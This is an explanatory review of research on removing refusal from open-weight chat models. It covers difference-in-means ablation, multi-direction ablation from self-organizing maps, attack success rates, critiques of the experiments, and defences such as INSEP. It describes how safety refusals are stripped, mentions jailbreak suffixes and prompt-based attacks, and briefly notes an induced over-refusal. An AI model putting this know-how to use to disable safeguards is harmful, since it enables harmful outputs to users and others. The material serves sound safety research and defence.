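# Removing refusal from language models along several directions found with self-organizing maps

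## Refusal and the single refusal direction

Refusal is when a safety-trained language model declines a request it treats as harmful. In November 2025, Piras, Mura and colleagues at the universities of Cagliari and Genoa reported in *SOM Directions are Better than One* that removing several related directions from a chat model's internal activity suppressed refusal more fully than removing one. They found the directions with a self-organizing map, an old method for summarising a cloud of data points. The paper appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual artificial intelligence conference.

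The "one" in the title refers to a result from 2024, and the newer claim makes sense only against it.

### Activations, and why the last token matters

After a language model learns to continue text, its developers train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, such as requests for something dangerous. Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) includes refusals of questions too incomplete to answer and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most work on refusal directions concerns only safety refusals.

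To process a prompt, the model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, between 28 and 42 of them in the models that Piras and colleagues tested. Each layer makes two additions to a token's vector x. An attention step adds information from the token itself and the tokens before it, and a small network then adds the result of a further calculation:

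x̃ = x + attention(x and the vectors before it)

x(next layer) = x̃ + network(x̃)

A token's activation at a given layer is the vector the model holds for that token there. Each layer adds to this vector rather than replacing it, so later layers can use what earlier ones wrote unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into probabilities for the next token.

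Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of the prompt is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. The model computes the first word of its answer from that token's activation. Chat models wrap every request in a template, so this token is usually part of a marker that opens the model's turn, not the user's final word. If the model is going to refuse, this activation should already show it. Joad and colleagues treat the activation just before the answer as the model's "decision state", and Piras and colleagues read their activations at the same point.

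In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues describe reading the last token as a convention and ask whether its activation encodes harmfulness, refusal or a mix of the two. They found a direction for harmfulness that differs from the refusal direction. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's assessment of whether the request was harmful.

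### How Arditi and colleagues found the direction

The 2024 result came from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on harmful and on harmless instructions, little more than a hundred of each, and averaged the activations for the two groups separately. Call the harmful average μ and the harmless average ν. Their difference in means is

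r = μ − ν

and it points from where harmless prompts typically lie to where harmful ones do. Every layer gives its own version of r, and so does every template token after the instruction. Arditi and colleagues tried all these candidates on further prompts. They kept the one that did most to stop refusal when they removed it and to cause refusal when they added it, while changing the model little in other respects. Their direction need not come from the very last token, then, although later work often reads it there.

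Removing a direction from an activation goes by the name of ablation. Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1. The product x·r̂ measures how far the activation x extends along r̂, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

x′ = x − (x·r̂)r̂

Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of thousands and averaged (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). For a harmful prompt with activation x = (5, 5), x·r̂ = 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, and 7 times r̂ is (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting this from x leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r̂, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

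Ablating r from the two averages moves both to (0.16, −0.12). They would coincide whatever the numbers, because the averages differ only along r. Individual prompts still differ after ablation because they also vary in other directions, which averaging hides. For example, the prompt that started at (5, 5) ends up 0.8 away from the shared average.

Arditi and colleagues ablated r̂ at every layer and token position to prevent later layers from adding it back. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but after ablation they refused fewer and began giving unsafe answers. The researchers searched each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and also had another model classify it as safe or unsafe, because an answer without those phrases can still be harmless.

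Arditi and colleagues also added r to the activations, only at the layer it came from, and this made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Both effects held across 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

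Arditi and colleagues also ran a smaller test that didn't involve editing activations. Certain nonsensical strings get a model to comply with a harmful request when a user appends them to it. In the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, one such string lowered the activation's component along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts, while a random string of the same length did not. The test covered only one model and one string, but the direction does seem to track something the model uses even when its activations aren't edited.

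The strength of the effect varied considerably between model families. Arditi and colleagues used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to measure the attack success rate, the share of requests whose answer a judge model classifies as compliant and harmful. After ablation, the rate was between 78 and 84 percent in three Qwen models. In the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, it was only 23, 7 and 4 percent with the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and 80, 61 and 63 percent without it. Even in the original data, then, removing one direction left much of the refusal in place in some models under some conditions.

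Arditi and colleagues called their finding an existence proof and said that their method of extracting the direction was probably not the best. They also left open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger".

### What it means for open-weight models

Someone who uses a model through a company's website can change only the input text, but anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, inspect them and change them. Ablation needs this access. Editing the parameters can also make the change permanent. Arditi and colleagues showed that editing them so that no layer can write along r̂ has exactly the same effect as ablating r̂ while the model runs. The edited model can then be used like any other downloaded model. This kind of edit is popularly called "abliteration".

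Arditi and colleagues estimated that the edit costs under $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. Unlike earlier methods based on further training, it requires no examples of harmful answers. Scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic mostly stayed within the margin of error, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues thought that their method made misuse only marginally easier, since further training could already remove refusal.

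Many people have since made use of that openness. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 repositories related to removing safeguards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Of these, 3,471 hold original uncensored models, and many of the rest are compressed copies or merges. The count covers safeguard removal in general, so it doesn't show how common ablation is. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes technical protections for open-weight models as immature and puts these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

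### Is a concept one direction?

The search for a single refusal direction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In an early example from 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman" in a language model's word vectors, suggesting that gender was a direction. Under this hypothesis, a single number measures how strongly a concept is present. For refusal, that number is x·r̂, the component of the activation x along the unit refusal direction r̂, and ablation sets it to zero.

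*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is represented linearly, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples count against the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute, but it is also hard to draw further conclusions from, because evidence for one concept in one model does not carry over to another concept or another model. The survey lists refusal among the concepts for which researchers have reported a linear direction.

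Describing the counterexamples requires two terms from geometry, subspace and manifold. A subspace is the flat set of all combinations of a few directions. One direction gives a straight line through the origin, and two give a plane. A manifold is a low-dimensional surface that may curve. A wire hoop lying on a tabletop is one-dimensional, because an ant on the wire can only go forward or back. But no straight line contains the hoop, and the smallest subspace that does is the whole plane of the tabletop. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applies the same idea to concepts, where a quantity with a range of values can form a curve, a cyclic quantity can form a loop, and a pair of quantities can form a sheet. Any of these may twist through more dimensions than it needs. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), for example, a model represents a running count of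 characters, a single quantity, on a rippling curve in a subspace of several dimensions.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and the months around another. To test whether models use the circle of days, they asked questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. When the researchers moved its activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average, the answer shifted towards the one for the new day. In early layers, the shift was almost as large as when they swapped in the entire activation from another question.

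Ablating one direction in the plane of that circle would flatten the circle onto a line, where many of the days would still be separate. Erasing the day requires ablating both directions. Engels and colleagues use the word "linear" carefully, because the circle lies in a small flat subspace, but that subspace has more than one dimension. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, add that the circle looks neat partly because of the viewing angle, and that it bends out of the plane in three dimensions.

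Researchers disagree about how much a shape like this reveals about a model's workings. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes curved manifolds as common in language models and reports that behaviour changes smoothly as researchers move an activation from one day of the week to the next. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B stores months in a circle but does not use the circle to calculate. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic, gets 14, and then converts the sum to February.

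*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether points between the days on the ring have meaning. If the ring were continuous, a point halfway from Wednesday to Thursday should mean something, perhaps late on Wednesday. Moving an activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. When the researchers moved activations around the ring at an early layer, behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. It changed smoothly only when they intervened close to the output. They interpret the days as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Representing these states still takes several dimensions, but the continuous curve through them may be something researchers have imposed.

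Piras and colleagues cite the weekday circle and similar findings as grounds for suspecting that refusal also occupies a manifold, which several closely related directions express together. This is an argument by analogy, and refusal has no cyclic order like that of the weekdays. A simpler reason to look for more directions is that the difference in means reduces all harmful prompts to a single average. If those prompts fall into distinct regions of activation space, each region has its own average, and subtracting the harmless average from each gives a separate direction.

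## Theory: how a self-organizing map yields several directions

Averaging each region of harmful prompts separately requires finding the regions first. Piras and colleagues used the self-organizing map, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced around 1981. The earliest versions modelled how the brain forms maps in which a cell's position corresponds to the stimulus it responds to. The method later became a practical tool for laying out complicated data on a flat grid, so that people can see which items resemble each other. Kohonen reports in *Essentials of the self-organizing map* (2013) that it had appeared in over 10,000 publications, on subjects from finance to the classification of galaxies.

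### Kohonen's algorithm

A self-organizing map has a fixed number of units, each with two positions. The first is its place on a grid, which never changes. The algorithm adjusts the second, which is a vector in the same space as the data. Here the data are a model's activations on harmful prompts, so each unit's vector is a point in activation space.

The vectors start at random or spread out over the plane in which the data vary most. The algorithm then repeats three steps many times:

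1. Draw a data point x at random.
2. Find the map unit whose vector is closest to x. This unit is the winner, c.
3. Move the winner's vector part of the way towards x, and move the vectors of its neighbours on the grid by smaller fractions.

For a unit i with vector wᵢ, the third step is

wᵢ(new) = wᵢ + α θ(c, i) (x − wᵢ)

The step size α is a number between 0 and 1 that usually shrinks during training. The neighbourhood function θ(c, i) equals 1 for the winner and falls towards 0 for units further from it on the grid.

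For example, a map might have three units in a row with the one-number vectors 1, 5 and 9. If the data point is 6, the middle unit wins. With α = 0.5 and θ = 0.5 for the two neighbours, the winner moves halfway to 6 and the neighbours move a quarter of the way, so the new vectors are 2.25, 5.5 and 8.25.

Because each draw pulls a whole patch of the grid in one direction, adjacent units end up with similar vectors. Kohonen advises starting with a wide neighbourhood, about half the diameter of the grid, and narrowing it gradually. The neighbourhood should stay wider than about half the spacing between units, or the process can no longer order them.

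Once the map has settled, the pulls on each unit balance out, and its vector is a weighted average of the data:

wᵢ = (sum of θ(c, i) x over all data points) / (sum of θ(c, i) over all data points)

Here c is the winner for each point x. Once settled, unit i is a local average that gives the most weight to points whose winner is i, followed by points whose winner is one of i's grid neighbours.

The method has two limits that matter for refusal. First, the researcher must choose the number of units, and Kohonen says the only way to do so is trial and error. A map with sixteen units will produce sixteen local averages whether the data fall into sixteen groups, three groups or none. Second, mathematicians understand the algorithm only in part. *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm* (2007) calls it "surprisingly resistant to a complete mathematical study". The first full proof that a map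 both becomes ordered and converges, from 1987, assumed evenly spread data and a very simple neighbourhood function. Activations with thousands of dimensions are far from that case, so confidence in using the method on them rests mostly on experience.

### Why not k-means?

A more common way to find regions is k-means clustering. It assigns every data point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Piras and colleagues prefer the self-organizing map for two reasons. They say k-means implicitly assumes round clusters, and that related methods with other distance measures still do not adapt to the local shape of the data. The map also preserves the data's layout by assigning nearby clusters to adjacent units, which suits their hypothesis that refusal occupies a continuous manifold.

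The first reason is weaker than it seems, because the map picks its winner by straight-line distance, as k-means does, and so divides up the space by the same rule. The two methods differ only in that the map also moves the winner's neighbours. *Self-Organising Neural Discrete Representation Learning à la Kohonen* (2023) points out that a map whose neighbourhood shrinks to zero is exactly k-means.

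Moving the winner's neighbours can still help during training. *SMLSOM* (2021) describes training as going from "soft", when each data point moves many units, to "hard", when it moves only one. This should make the map less likely than k-means to get stuck in a poor arrangement. But the benefit depends on a wide neighbourhood at the start, and Piras and colleagues used one narrower than Kohonen's recommended minimum, so the neighbours hardly moved. Their map was probably close to k-means. After training, they ignore the grid and treat the units as a pool of candidates. They did not run k-means for comparison, so it is unclear whether the choice of method matters.

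### A map with one unit recovers the mean

Piras and colleagues present their method as a generalisation of the difference in means, and the argument starts from a map with a single unit. That unit wins every draw and has no neighbours, so the update becomes

w(new) = w + α(x − w)

Suppose the step size is 1/t at step t and w starts at 0. With the samples 2, 4 and 9, the first step moves w all the way to 2. The second moves it halfway from 2 to 4, to 3. The third moves it a third of the way from 3 to 9, to 5. After each step, w is the average of the samples so far.

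With a constant step size, w never settles completely, because each new sample pulls it away again. How far it strays follows from a short calculation. Let μ be the mean of the data and V their total variance, meaning the average squared distance of a data point from μ. Subtracting μ from both sides of the update gives

w(new) − μ = (1 − α)(w − μ) + α(x − μ)

Now square both sides and take the expected value. If each sample is an independent draw, x − μ averages to zero whatever w is, so the cross term disappears. Writing D for the expected squared distance between w and μ,

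D(new) = (1 − α)² D + α² V

In the long run D stops changing. Setting D(new) = D and solving gives

D = α² V / (1 − (1 − α)²) = αV / (2 − α)

For the numbers 2, 4 and 9, drawn repeatedly at random, V is 26/3, or about 8.67. A step size of 0.1 leaves D at about 0.46, a typical distance of 0.68 from the mean. Reducing the step size to 0.01 cuts that distance to 0.21. A small enough step therefore brings the unit as close to the mean as desired, but training is slower.

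Proposition 1 in the paper makes the same point, but the formula is wrong as printed. For a constant step size below ½, Piras and colleagues state that

distance from w to μ after t steps ≤ (1 − α)ᵗ × (starting distance) + αV

The left side is a distance and V is a squared distance, so the two sides have different units. The inequality also fails in a simple case. If the data are 0.1 and −0.1, equally often, then μ = 0 and V = 0.01. A unit that starts at 0 is 0.1α from the mean after one step, but the upper bound given by the formula is only 0.01α. The version in the conference proceedings by Piras and colleagues contains the same error.

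Their proof is sound in outline. The mean is the point with the smallest average squared distance to the data, and the one-unit update is stochastic gradient descent on that quantity, meaning that it goes downhill using one random sample at a time. The proof then cites a theorem from Garrigos and Gower's *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023). Applied to this case, the theorem reads

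expected squared distance after t steps ≤ (1 − α)ᵗ × (starting distance)² + 2αV

The printed version omits the expectation, the squares and the factor of 2. Restoring the expectation and the squares is enough to make it true, because the exact long-run value αV/(2 − α) is smaller than αV whenever α is below 1. The conclusion that the unit gets arbitrarily close to the mean still holds if "arbitrarily close" refers to the expected squared distance and α can be made small.

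The proposition does not cover maps with several units. It also isn't a reason to prefer self-organizing maps, since k-means with one centre returns the mean too.

### One direction per unit

To turn the units into directions, Piras and colleagues subtract the harmless mean ν from each unit's vector, as Arditi and colleagues did with the harmful mean μ:

rᵢ = wᵢ − ν

With one unit, w is approximately μ, so the formula gives the single refusal direction. With several units, it gives a set of local differences in means.

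The method fits a self-organizing map only to the activations from harmful prompts. Piras and colleagues found the harmless activations more homogeneous and considered one average sufficient for them. They also note that a second map for harmless prompts would increase the number of candidate directions. With two maps of ten units each, pairing every unit of one with every unit of the other would give a hundred directions.

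A search then picks a few directions from the pool by trying combinations and measuring how often the altered model complies with harmful requests. Before this search, refusal affects only which layer the activations come from. The map uses only activations on harmful prompts, with no record of whether the model refused them.

### Why the directions resemble one another

Piras and colleagues found high cosine similarity between their directions and take this as a sign of a coherent refusal structure, but some of that similarity comes from the subtraction.

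Write each unit's vector as the harmful mean plus an offset, wᵢ = μ + dᵢ. Then

rᵢ = (μ − ν) + dᵢ

Each direction is the gap between the harmful and harmless means plus its own offset dᵢ. If the gap is large compared with the offsets, all the directions point roughly the same way, however the harmful prompts are arranged.

Put the harmless mean at the origin and the harmful mean at (10, 0), and suppose that two map units lie at (10, 3) and (10, −3). Each of these vectors is also a direction, since subtracting the origin changes nothing. Their cosine similarity is

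(10 × 10 − 3 × 3) / (10² + 3²) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83

The two units' offsets, (0, 3) and (0, −3), point in opposite directions, but the resulting directions are still similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. With units at (10, 10) and (10, −10), the offsets are as long as the gap and the cosine similarity is 0. Moving the harmless mean 10 further away from the original pair raises their similarity to 0.96, although the harmful prompts have not changed.

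In a space with thousands of dimensions, offsets need not be opposites and can all be at right angles to each other and to the gap. In that case, any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if the offsets are as long as the gap, and 0.92 if they are three tenths as long. So even units that have nothing in common beyond being harmful should give values well above zero.

The shared part matters because the gap is the difference in means, and removing that difference is known to lower refusal. But high similarity mostly means that the gap is long relative to the spread of the units. Finding out whether the regions themselves are related would require comparing the offsets.

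### Removing several directions in sequence

Ablating one direction subtracts the activation's component along it. To ablate several, Piras and colleagues remove one direction, then remove the next from what is left, and so on. They apply this sequence at the output of every layer.

If the directions are at right angles, each removal leaves the others alone and the order makes no difference. Directions from a self-organizing map are generally not at right angles. Take the activation x = (1, 1) and two directions of length 1, r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.866, 0.5), which are 30 degrees apart. Removing r₁ leaves (0, 1). This has a component of 0.5 along r₂, so the second step subtracts 0.5 × (0.866, 0.5) = (0.433, 0.25) and leaves

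(0, 1) − (0.433, 0.25) = (−0.433, 0.75)

The component along r₁ was zero after the first step, but removing r₂ brought some of it back with the opposite sign, and it is now −0.433.

In the reverse order, removing r₂ leaves (−0.183, 0.317), and then removing r₁ leaves (0, 0.317). The two orders give different results, and neither removes both directions completely. Piras and colleagues therefore count the same directions in a different order as a separate candidate in their search.

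Each single ablation is a projection, so repeating it changes nothing. A chain of projections is generally not itself a projection, as *A Kaczmarz algorithm for sequences of projections, infinite products, and applications* (2019) notes, so repeating the chain can change the result. Running the example's first chain again turns (−0.433, 0.75) into (−0.325, 0.563), which is three quarters as long. Each further pass multiplies the remainder's length by the same factor, the square of the cosine similarity. *When products of projections diverge* (2019) describes how repeated projections onto two lines approach the point where the lines meet, faster when the angle between them is larger. Similar directions are therefore slow to remove this way. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, ten further passes would still leave 36 percent of the remainder. A model does make many passes, one per layer, but each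 layer also adds new material between them.

A cleaner alternative is to remove a set of axes at right angles to each other that span the same subspace as the directions. Such axes always exist, and removing them one by one, in any order, clears the whole subspace. In the example, the axes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and nothing of x remains. Piras and colleagues argue that requiring right angles may discard meaningful directions. This could be true when searching for directions, but it doesn't apply to removing them, because the new axes cover every combination of the original directions.

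In both procedures, each step subtracts a multiple of one of the chosen directions. One application of a k-step chain can therefore change an activation only within the linear subspace that those directions span, which has at most k dimensions. This holds even if the units trace a curved manifold.

### Refusal or topic?

Subtracting one direction from another cancels the harmless mean:

r₁ − r₂ = (w₁ − ν) − (w₂ − ν) = w₁ − w₂

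The difference between two regions of harmful prompts lies in the subspace that joint ablation of several directions acts on. Joint ablation therefore acts on contrasts among harmful prompts as well as on the contrast between harmful and harmless ones.

The theory doesn't establish what those contrasts are. They could be different ways in which the model represents refusal, or they could reflect differences in the harmful prompts' subject, length and wording, because the algorithm places its units according to any variation that is large enough. Piras and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the refusal manifold directly, and they use the activations on harmful prompts as a stand-in for it.

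Suppose the first number of an activation alone determines whether a model refuses, and the second records only the topic. Harmless prompts lie around (0, 0), requests about fraud at (10, 3) and requests about weapons at (10, −3). A map with two units would place one at each topic, yielding two directions. Ablating the fraud direction alone would move a weapons request from (10, −3) to about (1.65, −5.50), which removes most of the first number. Ablating the weapons direction would do the same for a fraud request. Both directions would therefore pass a test of whether removing them lowers refusal, even though refusal in this model depends on a single direction.

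## Experiments: what happens when several directions are removed

Piras and colleagues tested whether removing several directions makes models comply with more harmful requests than removing one. They used eight open-weight chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters: two Llama models, four Qwen models, Gemma-2-9B, and a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers had hardened against attacks. Each model kept its default system prompt.

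The experiments used the same 159 HarmBench test requests as Arditi and colleagues. As in that study, a judge model determined which answers counted towards the attack success rate.

Piras and colleagues computed the single direction from the same prompts and at the same layer as the multiple directions. They then removed between two and seven directions, running a new search for each number, so the best set of five need not contain the best set of four. The table gives attack success rates in percent, using the number of directions that worked best on each model.

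| Model | Unmodified | One direction | Several directions | Number removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.1 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0 | 15.1 | 88.1 | 6 or 7 |
| Qwen-7B | 43.4 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 5 |
| Qwen-14B | 45.6 | 74.8 | 91.8 | 6 or 7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5 | 88.1 | 93.7 | 5, 6 or 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 | 78.0 | 96.0 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 38.9 | 96.3 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B, hardened | 0.0 | 5.0 | 25.8 | 5 |

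Removing several directions increased compliance more than removing one on every model, and the average compliance rate rose from 48 to 80 percent. The gains were largest where removing one direction had left most of the refusal in place, and small on Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, where it had already removed most of it. Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B also complied with more than 40 percent of the requests before any modification, so there was less refusal to remove.

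The number of directions that had to be removed varied by model. On Llama-3-8B, removing two directions reached 82.4 percent, and removing five more added less than 6 points. On Llama-2-7B, the rate rose gradually, from 7.5 percent with two directions to 25.8 with three, 45.9 with four and 54.7 with five. On Qwen-14B, removing two directions succeeded on only one more request than removing one, and the improvement came with the third.

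Piras and colleagues also ran two prompt-based attacks, which leave the model unchanged and optimise text to accompany each request. The stronger one reached 91.2 percent on Llama-3-8B, the only case where a prompt-based attack did better than removing several directions. On Llama-2-7B it reached 57.9 percent, within two requests of the result from removing several directions. Removing directions doesn't require separate optimisation for each request, because the same set is used for all of them.

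### The hardened Mistral model

The developers of the hardened Mistral model had trained it further with representation rerouting, which diverts a model's activations from their usual course when it handles harmful content. The model withstood almost everything else that Piras and colleagues tried. The two prompt-based attacks succeeded on 0.6 and 1.6 percent of requests, and removing one direction succeeded on 5.0 percent.

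Removing two directions raised the rate to 16.4 percent, and removing five raised it to 25.8 percent, or 41 requests. The rate then fell to 20.8 percent with six directions and 18.3 percent, or 29 requests, with seven. Piras and colleagues attribute this drop to the search, which has many more possibilities to cover as the number of directions grows. Because order matters, sixteen map units give 240 ways to choose two directions and nearly 58 million ways to choose seven. A search that tries only a tiny fraction of these can easily miss a good set.

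Another possibility is that removing more directions damaged the answers. Nonsense answers lower the attack success rate just as refusals do, so the rate alone can't show which caused the drop. The drop of 12 requests is also not very large, given that each number of directions had only one search.

### How fair is the comparison?

The way the directions were selected gave the several directions an advantage over the single one. Piras and colleagues searched for the combination with the highest attack success rate, which is also what the experiment measures, on a separate set of harmful requests. They chose the single direction only by layer, using a proxy for attack success, namely how far removing the direction lowered the probability of typical refusal words.

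Piras and colleagues' search starts at two directions, so they report no control in which the same search picks the one map unit's direction that gives the most harmful answers when removed by itself. Without that control, the table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from removing more directions and how much from choosing them better.

The experiments partly test whether one better direction could work as well as several. They include an earlier method that trains a single direction by gradient descent. On Gemma-2-9B, removing the most effective direction it found reached 91.8 percent, compared with 38.9 percent for the difference in means and 96.3 percent for several directions, so one better direction gave most of the gain on that model. On the Llama models, the trained direction did far worse than several directions, reaching only 32.1 percent on Llama-3-8B and 1.3 percent on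 Llama-2-7B. On Qwen-14B it did worse than the difference in means. A better single direction may still exist for these models, but this method didn't find it.

Another problem is that Piras and colleagues measured 0.0 percent for single-direction ablation on Llama-2-7B, where Arditi and colleagues had reported 22.6. Piras and colleagues say in a footnote that they could not reproduce the earlier value with their setup. One possible reason is that Arditi and colleagues also considered directions from template tokens before the last one. The gain from several directions is still large when measured against the published value, but it falls from 59.1 points to 36.5.

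The "several directions" column also shows the best of six results on the test requests, which slightly favours it. This matters little for Llama-3-8B, where every number of directions from two to seven gave over 82 percent, but more for the hardened Mistral model, where the best result is 25.8 percent and the average over the six settings is 20.3.

The smallest gaps are 9 out of 159 requests on Qwen2.5-3B and 11 on Qwen-7B. If the two rates came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 percentage points on Qwen2.5-3B and 4 on Qwen-7B. Both gaps are less than twice the standard error, so chance could plausibly explain them. A request-by-request comparison would be a more sensitive test, but the paper doesn't include one. Piras and colleagues report margins of error that are all below 1 point, but these come from repeated judging and leave out the variation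 between searches and between sets of requests.

The experiments' largest omission is a test of general ability. Unlike Arditi and colleagues, Piras and colleagues neither screened their directions for side effects nor ran standard tests of knowledge and reasoning after removing them. Their search selected sets of directions only by attack success, so it could have chosen sets that harm the model's other abilities. The judge would detect incoherent answers to harmful requests, but not a decline in the model's arithmetic.

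### Tests on newer models

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, November 2026) fills part of this gap. It compares ways of removing refusal on ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, released between 2024 and August 2026. The models form five pairs of an older and a newer release, mainly to test whether newer models resist removal more. They did in some pairs but not in others, depending on the method.

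Three of the methods are relevant to the number of directions. One removes the plain difference in means, and another removes four directions from a self-organizing map. The third is a refined single-direction edit that first subtracts the part of the direction shared with the average harmless activation, then restores the scale of the edited parameters. Here the single-direction methods were tuned too, with the same kind of automated search as the four-direction method. Young then measured how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused, so a lower count means more complete removal.

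All ten models refused fewer requests after the map-based edit than after the plain one. On average, they refused 80 percent of the requests before editing, 52 percent after the plain edit and 33 percent after the map-based edit. The plain edit did not lower refusal on Gemma-4-31B, a 2026 release.

The refined single-direction edit did better still, with an average of 21 percent. It left less refusal than the map-based edit on seven of the ten models, by 20 points or more on five of them. The two edits were within 4 points of each other on four models, and on Olmo-3.1-32B the map-based edit left 23 points less refusal.

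Young repeated the searches on the two smallest models and found that the refusal rate varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the difference between two single runs should have a standard deviation of about 13. By that measure, only four of the ten gaps between the plain and the map-based edit are convincing on their own. But the map-based edit did better in all ten comparisons, and the chance of that would be only 1 in 1,024 if neither edit were better and the models were independent.

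The map-based edit is probably better than the plain one, but the extra directions may not be the reason. It also restores the scale of the edited parameters, as the refined single-direction edit does but the plain one does not. It differs slightly from the method of Piras and colleagues because it converts its directions into perpendicular axes and removes them with decreasing strength. The success of the refined edit suggests that the method of removal can matter as much as the number of directions removed.

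Young also measured how the edits affected the models' abilities, using five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming. Across all methods, the average change per model ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. The map-based edit's worst loss on a single test was 8.4 points, in programming, on Gemma-4-31B. Removing several directions can therefore leave a model's abilities largely intact. However, Young accepted only edits that barely changed the model's first word on harmless prompts. Piras and colleagues set no such limit, so their edits could have done more damage.

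Another comparison is less favourable to map-based ablation. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of ablation on eight undefended models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. Map-based ablation averaged 0.42 and single-direction ablation 0.46. The gap was much larger on Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.20 against 0.80, whereas Piras and colleagues had found that removing several directions worked clearly better on that model.

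The two studies differ in the requests they used, the judges, and how they chose what to remove. Brugere and colleagues picked the layer for each attack with a score that penalised side effects, while Piras and colleagues searched only for attack success. That difference may explain the reversal, though no one has tested it. Removing several directions taken from a map doesn't guarantee a stronger effect than removing one.

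### Defences

If removing one direction disables refusal, a developer could try to make that direction useless to an attacker before releasing the model. Two defences from late 2026 do this in different ways. For both, an open question is whether the protection survives when an attacker removes several directions.

INSEP, by Brugere and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, retrains a small part of the model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference in means. For each group of prompts, take the components of the activations along that direction. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two groups' averages and v₁ and v₂ their variances. Training reduces

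d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

With averages of 10 and 0 and variances of 4, d is 100/8 = 12.5. Moving the averages to 2 apart lowers d to 0.5. Halving every activation would leave it at 12.5, because the variances shrink along with the squared gap, so the model can't satisfy the objective just by scaling everything down. Other parts of the objective penalise the model if it stops refusing harmful requests or stops answering harmless ones. Refusal then has to depend on something other than the direction the attacker estimates.

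In Llama-3.2-1B, the component along the difference in means ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.7 percent of the time before training and 48.8 percent of the time afterward, which is about chance. A different direction, which the researchers computed to tell the two groups apart, still separated them almost perfectly after training, yet removing it from the defended model barely raised harm. Brugere and colleagues conclude that this direction tracks the content of the prompts and not the decision to refuse.

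Brugere and colleagues tested the INSEP defence against map-based ablation. Averaged over the eight models, harm fell from 0.42 without the defence to 0.11 with it. Under single-direction ablation, it fell from 0.46 to 0.08. Map-based ablation was the strongest of five attacks on four of the eight defended models, more than any other attack. The researchers attribute this to map-based ablation removing local directions that INSEP's training does not affect.

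INSEP had modest side effects on most models. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed on Qwen2.5-7B, but the defended Phi-4 refused 22 percent of harmless requests that sound harmful. No undefended model in the study refused more than about 10 percent of them. The results may also overstate how well the defence works, because the attacks estimated their directions from prompts that largely overlap with the defence's training data. INSEP did not protect against an attacker who trains the model further on harmful examples. On Llama-3.2-1B, harm after such training was 0.72 with the defence and 0.73 without it.

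Brugere and colleagues also applied representation rerouting, the method behind the hardened Mistral model, to all eight of their models. Under map-based ablation, average harm was 0.24, so the method offered some protection but less than INSEP, and it offered none on Qwen2.5-7B. On their own version of Mistral-7B it kept harm very low, but only 62 percent of the answers were coherent. Some of the apparent resistance of hardened models may therefore come from incoherent answers.

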